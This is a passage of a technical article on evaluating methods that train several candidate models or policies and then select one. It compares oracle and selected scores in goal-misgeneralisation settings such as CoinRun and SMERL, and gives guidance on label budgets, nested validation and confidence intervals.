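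With 50,000 test levels, each rate has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so random variation in the test levels cannot explain these differences. Random variation between training runs might explain some of them. The paper gives one number per agent and no results from repeated runs.

### What the coin rates say about selection

The paper does not report an experiment on step 4. It says that the person "would select" the image with the coin, and 71.70% is the result if they do. That makes it an oracle score for the choice between these two reward functions. The selected score depends on how often people choose wrongly. If $e$ is that error rate and $A_0$ is the coin rate of an agent trained on $R_0$, then

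$$S = 71.70\,(1-e) + A_0\, e.$$

Armstrong and colleagues do not report $A_0$. The standard agent's score is the obvious substitute, because that agent also goes right. Assuming $A_0 = 59.13$, the formula becomes $S = 71.70 - 12.57e$, so each 10 percentage points of human error lower $S$ by about 1.3 points. Choosing between the reward functions by coin toss would give an average of 65.4%.

The averaging agent scored 65.42%, so on this assumption averaging the reward functions does about as well as guessing, although it removes the risk of ending up with the 59.13% agent. Anyone who picks the right image more than half of the time would do better than averaging.

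This conclusion depends on that assumption. The agent trained on $R_1$ had 100,000 time steps of practice on the test levels, while the standard agent had none. The same practice with $R_0$ might produce an agent that survives longer and passes more coins, or one that reaches the end more directly and passes fewer. Averaging does better than a coin toss only if $A_0$ is below 59.14%. If $A_0$ were 55.50%, a coin toss would give 63.6%, and a person would need to be right at least 61% of the time to match averaging.

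It is a little surprising that averaging does not do better. Although two classifiers that disagree on a photograph cannot both be right, one policy can sometimes satisfy two goals, for example by getting the coin and then continuing to the right. But in Langosco and colleagues' training levels, reaching the coin ends the episode. If the same holds in the test levels, an agent that takes a coin halfway along gives up the reward for reaching the end. The average of $R_0$ and $R_1$ is then the same for both outcomes, and the only reason to prefer the coin is that it comes sooner.

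Even the best agent missed the coin on 28.3% of the levels. It may have died on the way, $R_1$ may be an imperfect version of "get the coin", or 100,000 time steps may have been too few. A policy trained on the true reward in the same levels would show how much of this loss is avoidable, but the paper does not include one. Nor can other researchers easily rerun the experiment, because Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as proprietary. (The ACE method published in 2025 is for classification.)

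Researchers could easily measure the human error rate by showing many people pairs of images and counting the wrong choices. Anyone who knows that the game is about coins would probably find the question easy. If people are wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, taking a majority over three pairs would recover about 0.9 of the 1.3 points lost with one pair.

Armstrong and colleagues expect agents to eventually make this choice themselves, but an agent would need outside information to do so, just as a rule for choosing between classifiers does.

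Shah, Varma and colleagues discuss using human judgement in a different way. The system keeps every function that fits the training data and asks a person whenever the functions disagree. This avoids committing to the wrong goal after one bad answer, but it could require a question on almost every level. Shah, Varma and colleagues warn that the system may be too conservative if it acts only when all the functions agree.

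### Trying out several policies

Armstrong and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied diversification to reinforcement learning before. This can hold only for diversifying reward functions, because Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, had already trained diverse policies and selected among them in the test environment. Their method, SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning), is meant for changes such as a new obstacle in a robot's path.

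SMERL trains one network that takes a policy number $z$ as an extra input, so each value of $z$ gives a different policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to work out $z$ from the states that the agent visits. The agent's reward is

$$r + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\big[R \ge R^{*}-\varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $R$ is the policy's return and $R^{*}$ is the return of an ordinarily trained agent. The discriminator gives probability $q(z \mid s)$ to the correct policy number in state $s$, and $p(z)$ is the probability of guessing it. With five policies, the bonus before weighting by $\alpha$ is zero if the discriminator can only guess and $\ln 5$, about 1.61, if it is certain. A policy gets this bonus only while its return is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^{*}$, much as DivDis heads have to stay accurate on the source labels while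 they diverge elsewhere.

To choose among the five policies, the user runs each for one episode in the test environment and keeps the one with the highest return. The label budget is therefore five episodes of observed reward, each up to 200 or 500 time steps long depending on the task. Kumar and colleagues then run the chosen policy five more times and report the average return, so the final score excludes the selection episode, which may have been lucky. They repeated the experiment with three seeds.

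The SMERL paper tests the method on three simulated robots, a half-cheetah, a walker and a hopper. The test environments added an obstacle, a force on one joint or a temporary motor failure. SMERL was at least as robust as five ordinarily trained policies with the same selection step. Those five usually beat a single ordinary policy, so some of the benefit of having several policies does not depend on the diversity bonus.

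These scores depend on test information beyond the five test episodes, because Kumar and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ by trying twelve combinations on the half-cheetah with an obstacle of one height. They used the same values for all the other tests, so this tuning favours SMERL mainly on the half-cheetah obstacle task.

They also report the return of every policy for one seed. The half-cheetah's returns are negative because its reward is the negative of its distance from a target.

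| Test (size of force) | Policy with the best training return | Mean of five policies | Best of five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (50) | 787.6 | 405.8 | 787.6 |
| Walker (70) | 474.8 | 215.5 | 513.9 |
| Hopper (70) | 376.3 | 564.3 | 630.0 |
| Hopper (90) | 191.0 | 522.3 | 635.2 |
| Half-cheetah (300) | −424.1 | −528.1 | −222.7 |
| Half-cheetah (500) | −669.5 | −709.3 | −283.7 |

Training return is a good guide for choosing a policy for the walker but not for the hopper. At the largest hopper force, the policy with the best training return performed worst of the five, with a selection gap of 444.2, compared with an expected gap of 112.9 for a random choice. The other four policies all scored at least 547, so a trial only has to rule out the bad one. The appendix does not give the number of episodes behind each return, and some of the highest values may be partly luck.

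Quality-diversity search can also supply candidates for this kind of selection. It builds an archive of the best policy it finds for each type of behaviour. If a user chooses from the archive by running policies in the changed environment, evaluators have to report the same details as for SMERL: the number of trial episodes, whether the user observes the reward, and whether the final score comes from new episodes.

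### Why trial and error needs the reward

This selection is impossible if the user cannot measure the return in the test environment. In Armstrong and colleagues' setting, the agent can run in the test levels any number of times but gets no feedback on whether a run succeeded. Scoring the policies with the learned reward functions doesn't help, because the coin-seeking policy would do best under $R_1$ and the right-going policy best under $R_0$. The user would still have to choose between the reward functions.

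SMERL might not find a coin-seeking policy. On the CoinRun training levels, a policy that seeks the coin and one that goes right can follow the same path. The discriminator could not tell them apart, so they would earn no diversity bonus. SMERL could instead produce five policies that reach the right end by different routes.

SMERL's theoretical guarantee does not cover this case. It applies to test environments whose best policy is nearly optimal in training and follows the same distribution of paths in both environments. The coin-seeking policy is nearly optimal in training, but its paths differ because it ends its run at the right end of the level in training and often in the middle in testing. SMERL is designed for situations where the goal is known and the usual way of reaching it stops working.

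### Noisy returns

A classifier with fixed weights gives the same answer each time it sees the same photograph. A policy's return can vary from one episode to the next, because levels differ and some policies choose actions at random. Suppose two policies have average returns that differ by $\Delta$, and each return has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the user runs each policy for $k$ episodes and the noise is roughly normal, the chance of choosing the worse policy is

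$$P(\text{wrong policy}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{k}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta = \sigma = 100$, one episode each gives a 24% chance of a wrong choice and an expected loss of 24 points of return. Four episodes each reduce these to about 8% and 8 points.

One episode per policy may be enough for SMERL's simulated robots, because Kumar and colleagues remove one source of noise by testing each policy with its mean action, and the differences between policies are often large. One episode would be far too little for CoinRun, where an episode can only succeed or fail. Suppose two policies get the coin on 71.70% and 59.13% of the levels, and the user tries each on one level with the reward visible. Breaking ties at random, the user would pick the better policy only 56% of the time. Being right 95% of the time would take about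 76 levels per policy. A reliable answer to Armstrong and colleagues' question about two images would be much more useful than a few rewarded trials.

Trials can also be risky. A simulated hopper can fall over without consequences, but finding the bad policy on a real robot requires running it, which may damage the robot.

### Wrong goals and incompetence

A low return does not show why a policy failed. For example, two CoinRun policies could both get the coin on 60% of the levels, so choosing by coin rate alone would treat them as equal. The first reaches the end without the coin on another 35% and dies or gets stuck on 5%, while the second has these two rates swapped. The first probably pursues the wrong goal, so a user should look for a different hypothesis. The second may have the right goal and need more training.

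Langosco and colleagues therefore count the two kinds of failure separately. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in capability, and one that misses the coin but reaches the end has misgeneralised its goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the test environment. They suggest checking this by testing whether the agent can do the task well after a small amount of extra training.

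In a more recent experiment, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, placed together in a maze, and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. These counts distinguish agents that prefer the wrong object from agents that cannot get through the maze.

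It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. Colour had more influence in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. A user who relied on either experiment to predict the goal learned in the other would have been wrong.

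Even the right reward function may not produce a policy with the right goal. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. Step 5 of Armstrong and colleagues' method reduces this risk by training the agent on levels where the coin is often away from the wall.

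### Levels on which the goals differ

If the coin is on the agent's way, both goals lead to success, so the level provides little evidence of which one the agent pursues. This probably explains why the always-right agent gets 55.50% and why telling the two policies apart takes so many random levels. Suppose a user picks levels with the coin well off the usual path, and a coin-seeking policy gets it 70% of the time and a right-going policy 5%. Testing each policy on one level would then identify the coin-seeking policy about 82% of the time, and testing each on three levels would do so about 97% of the time. The best levels for choosing a policy may be unrepresentative, as with photographs on which two classifiers disagree, so a score on them does not predict the score in ordinary use.

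In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define two kinds of game level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one, and distinguishing otherwise. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner during training. Levels with the cheese in that corner are non-distinguishing, and most others are distinguishing.

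They test their agents on 256 distinguishing levels from each game. Some of these levels have no solution, so a perfect score is impossible. They use agents trained only on distinguishing levels as a guide to the highest return to expect. The ACE experiment has no such comparison.

Their measure of failure is regret, the difference between a policy's expected return on level $\theta$ and the best that any policy could achieve there:

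$$\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A selection gap compares the selected policy with the best policy in the learned set. If all five policies in a set go right, the selection gap can be zero while the regret is large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use methods that look for levels with high estimated regret and train on those more often. In the cheese game, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels failed unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, but all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. In a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return badly.

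These methods need a reliable reward on the distinguishing levels during training, and a user who has one may not need to choose between hypotheses. Abdel Sadek et al. and Brown and Young both study single policies, so neither paper measures a selection gap or how often a person would pick the right goal.

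## Running and reporting an evaluation with both scores

An oracle score needs only trained heads and a labelled test set. A selected score also needs a selection rule, labels for applying it, and test data that are not used in the selection.

Choosing a head with the same labels that later score it inflates the score. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates this kind of error with a constructed dataset of 60 examples. The labels are random and the 10,000 features are meaningless, so no classifier can be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new examples. Using all 60 labels to select the most promising features, and only then cross-validating a classifier, gives 93.3% accuracy. Repeating the selection inside each training fold gives 51.7%. With only a few heads to choose from, the error is smaller than in this example.

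### The steps in order

1. Write down the selection rule, the metric that defines the best head, the number of heads, the label budgets and the way to break ties.
2. Divide the data into five parts: source training data, source validation data, unlabelled target data, a pool of labelled target examples for selection, and a final test set.
3. Choose the hyperparameters and the length of training using source validation data. If this step uses target labels, add them to the label budget.
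4. Train every method and every baseline with several seeds.
5. For each seed and each budget, draw labels from the selection pool, apply the rule and record which head it picks. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
6. Open the final test set once, and record which examples each head gets right.
7. Calculate all the scores from that record. The selected score is the average test score of the heads picked in step 5.

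Evaluators should make every decision in the first step. Nakai and colleagues, for example, decided in advance whether a high or a low value of each measure would count as good. Baygin and colleagues add that if someone changes the model because of its results on a test set, that set has become development data, and the changed model needs a new test set.

The selection pool is larger than the budget so that the evaluator can simulate many users, each of whom obtains only 16 labels. A rule that ranks examples by disagreement would choose the same 16 from the same pool every time, so the evaluator can draw a random subset of the pool for each simulated user and rank the examples within it.

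The pool and the test set should not share patients, speakers or anything else that will be new when the classifier is in use. In another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, 30 people contribute 20 brain recordings each. Splitting the data by recording gives 97.0% accuracy and splitting by person gives 71.0%, because splitting by recording lets the classifier recognise people it has already seen.

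Kay and colleagues score each chosen model on the same pool that supplied the labels. This suits a user who only wants predictions for that pool. Sixteen labels are also only 0.3% of a pool of 5,000, so they hardly affect the score. A claim about future data still needs separate test examples.

When labelled target examples are too scarce to divide, nested validation can use each one for both purposes at different times. The evaluator splits the $n$ examples into $K$ folds, picks a head $i_o$ using only labels from outside fold $o$, and scores it on that fold:

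$$S_{\text{nested}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o=1}^{K}\ \sum_{k \in \text{fold } o} c_{i_o k}.$$

With 200 examples and ten folds, the evaluator can draw the 16 labels for each choice from the 180 examples outside the held-out fold. Nested validation usually takes many training runs. By Baygin and colleagues' formula, comparing 16 hyperparameter settings with ten outer and five inner folds takes 10 × (5 × 16 + 1) = 810. Here one run per setting, or 16 in total, is enough because the networks never train on the target labels. With two heads per setting, the evaluator can choose among the same 32 candidates in every fold.

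This separation matters more as the number of candidates grows. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), which presents a validation method for scientific data, cites experiments on small samples in which ordinary cross-validation overestimated accuracy by more as the search over settings grew. Nested cross-validation removed this bias but made the estimates more variable.

It also helps to check, before labelling, whether the label budget is large enough. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) calculates, from the models' predictions alone, a minimum number of labels for being certain which model is best on a fixed pool. With fewer labels, no way of choosing examples can provide that certainty. For plain accuracy, suppose two heads disagree on 1,000 examples and the first 16 labels all favour one head. The remaining 984 could still favour the other. Certainty takes at least 500 labels, so a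 16-label rule can only make the right choice likely. If the budget is too small, the paper recommends raising it, accepting a small loss or changing the set of candidates before reading any labels.

### What to report

- The score of ordinary training (ERM), with and without the selection labels. Useful baselines include several ordinary networks with the same selection rule, and one whose last layer the evaluator refits on the same labels, as in DFR. They separate the benefit of diversification from the benefit of having labels.
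- The mean-head score, which a selection rule has to beat to be worth using.
- The ensemble score, which a user can get without choosing a head.
- The oracle score, with the number of heads it is the best of and whether the maximum is for each seed or over all seeds.
- The selected score with 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 labels. From 1 to 64, each budget is four times the last, which halves the sampling error.
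- How often the rule picks the best head at each budget.
- Intervals that include errors of selection.
- Every target label or group label that went into training, tuning or the choice of unlabelled data.

Several label budgets are necessary because the ranking of two procedures can change as labels accumulate. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) compares ways of finding the best language model on 23 data sets. On six of them, another procedure identified the best model more often at first, but the paper's method overtook it within the first 16% of the budget.

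*Which LLM to pick?* (2026) reports both the probability of finding the best model and the regret. These measures can rank selection methods differently. In Nakai and colleagues' results, choosing by validation loss gave a network in the top fifth 23.1% of the time, compared with 20.3% for a random choice, but its mean normalised regret was worse than chance. Its bad choices must therefore have had higher regret than those made at random.

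A report on a rule for choosing which examples to label should also give results for random labelling. In *AgentSSL* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that build machine-learning models with unlabelled data, selection with at most 25 labels had much lower regret than selection with none. Random labelling did very well, and it had the lowest average regret of all the active-selection methods tested on the benchmark's baseline tasks.

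### Two methods that change places

The numbers in this example are invented. Method A trains eight heads, one with a test accuracy of 86% and seven with 70%. Method B trains two heads, with accuracies of 82% and 50%. The baseline is an ordinary network whose last layer the evaluator refits on the same randomly chosen labels. The numbers in brackets show how often the rule, which breaks ties at random, picks the best head.

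| Score | Method A | Method B | Baseline | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 86.0 | 82.0 | | A has trained the better head |
| Ensemble | 77.0 | 70.0 | | A is better for a user who combines the heads |
| Selected, 0 labels (mean head) | 72.0 (12.5%) | 66.0 (50%) | 61.0 | A is better for a user who picks at random |
| Selected, 1 label | 72.4 (15%) | 71.1 (66%) | 61.0 | A is slightly better |
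| Selected, 4 labels | 74.3 (27%) | 76.6 (83%) | 63.0 | B is better |
| Selected, 16 labels | 78.8 (55%) | 81.4 (98%) | 70.0 | B is better |
| Selected, 64 labels | 84.9 (93%) | 82.0 (100%) | 78.0 | A is better |

The methods' ranking changes twice, once between 1 and 4 labels and again between 16 and 64. Method B needs few labels because its only wrong head is 32 points worse than the right one. Method A has seven wrong heads, each only 16 points behind its best, and with 16 labels one of them often scores highest by chance. Method A matches Method B at 82 when it picks its best head 75% of the time, since 86 − 0.25 × 16 = 82.

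A paper that reported only oracle scores would show A ahead by 4 points, and one that reported only the 16-label result would show B ahead by 2.6. Both would be correct, but neither would help a user with four labels, whose best option is A's ensemble at 77.0. The baseline's gap to the better method also narrows from 11.4 points with 16 labels to 6.9 with 64, so the baseline might win with a few hundred.

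Tie-breaking matters a lot at the small budgets. Suppose B's two heads disagree on half of the target data. A single random label then leaves them tied half of the time. Breaking ties at random gives the 71.1% in the table, always favouring the better head gives 79.1%, and always favouring the worse one gives 63.1%. An evaluator could favour the better head by accident. In a method that trains its models in sequence, such as D-BAT, the second model may nearly always be the one that avoids the shortcut, so breaking ties in favour of the later model would add as many as 8 points that did not come from the label.

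### An interval for the gap

Suppose method A's results with 16 labels come from five seeds. Each selected score below is an average over 1,000 draws of labels.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 88.0 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Selected | 81.5 | 75.6 | 84.2 | 73.9 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Gap | 6.5 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

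The oracle and selected scores rise and fall together, because a seed that trains a good head helps both. The evaluator should therefore calculate the gap for each seed first and then the interval:

$$\bar{G} \pm t\,\frac{s_G}{\sqrt{R}},$$

where $s_G$ is the standard deviation of the gaps, $R$ is the number of seeds and $t$ is 2.78 for a 95% interval with five seeds. The result is 7.2 ± 1.3 points. Treating the two rows as unrelated samples would give about 7.2 ± 5.4, which is much too wide.

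Pairing seeds in this way across two methods helps only if the paired runs share something that affects both methods' scores, such as a data split, and not just a seed number.

The number of label draws also affects how precise the average score is. With 16 labels, method A scores either 86% or 70%, so its standard deviation across draws is about 8 points. An average over five draws has a standard error of 3.6 points, which is more than the difference between A and B at that budget. With 1,000 draws, the standard error falls to about 0.25 points.

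Averaging over many draws removes the random variation between draws from the interval, so the report should also give the spread of individual results.

Neither calculation accounts for the uncertainty that comes from a limited test set. An evaluator can estimate that uncertainty by resampling the test data many times, keeping each patient's images together and using the same sample for every head. Resampling does not remove the upward bias in the best observed score, and it can miss connections between results. Nakai and colleagues warn that their own intervals do not account for the architectures or trained networks shared by some of their sets of candidates.

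### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low oracle score | Training produced no good head | Train the same network on plenty of labelled target data. If that also scores low, the network or the task is the limit |
| High oracle score, wide gap | Too few labels, or misleading ones | Raise the budget. If the gap stays wide, compare ranked labels with random ones |
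| Gap that vanishes on a second test split | Luck inflated the best score | Pick the best head on one split and score it on the other |
| Selected score no better than the mean-head score | The rule has no useful information, or the heads are equally good | Compare the oracle and mean-head scores. If they are close, there is little to select |
| Selected score below the mean-head score | The rule favours the wrong feature | See which heads it picks, and test whether they follow the shortcut |
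| Average accuracy fine, worst-group accuracy poor | The rule selects by the wrong metric, or no head does well on every group | Look at each head's score on each group |

Two causes can occur together, for example when a set has both a low oracle score and a wide gap.

### Reading a paper that gives only an oracle score

An oracle score sets an upper limit on the selected score, though not on the ensemble score.

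A lower limit requires more information. If the paper gives the mean-head score $M$, a head chosen at random scores $O - M$ points below the best head on average, and a useful selection rule has a smaller gap. For a set of two heads, the other head's score is $2M - O$. If the paper reports how often the heads disagree, each head's score is below the best head's by at most the share of examples on which the two disagree.

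Even without those numbers, a reader can calculate a guaranteed minimum for a rule that labels $m$ random target examples and keeps the most accurate of $N$ heads. The chosen head did at least as well on the labels as the truly best head. The rule can therefore lose accuracy only if the labels underrated the best head or flattered the chosen one. The first error averages out to zero. The average of the second is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2m)}$, the same term that limits the sampling loss in K2P, so

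$$E[G] \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2m}}.$$

With eight heads, the selected score is on average at most 25.5 points below the oracle score with 16 labels, and at most 12.7 points below with 64. From an oracle score of 86% alone, a reader could conclude that the selected score would average at least 60.5% with 16 labels and 73.3% with 64. Method A's selected scores in the example are much higher, at 78.8% and 84.9%, so the guarantee holds but is pessimistic. It covers only average accuracy when the examples to label are chosen at random.

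The most useful thing to request is a table showing which test examples each head got right under each seed. With it, a reader can calculate the oracle and mean-head scores, and can simulate random labelling at any budget by selecting on one part of the test set and scoring on the rest. For eight heads, five seeds and 5,000 test examples, the table is about 25 kilobytes. Group labels would add the worst-group scores, and the heads' predicted probabilities would allow ensembles and ranked labelling. For a policy in a game, the equivalent is a list of episode returns, if the reward is observable. A reader should also ask who chose the hyperparameters and with which labels.

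Without such data, an oracle score cannot show which of two methods a user should choose, as the invented example illustrates. Comparing a diversified set's oracle score with the score of a single ordinary network also cannot show that the set beats ordinary training, because the best of several ordinary networks would score higher than a single one too. If the oracle score is too low, for example because the best head reaches 60% and the user needs 80%, no rule for picking one head will be good enough, however many labels it uses.
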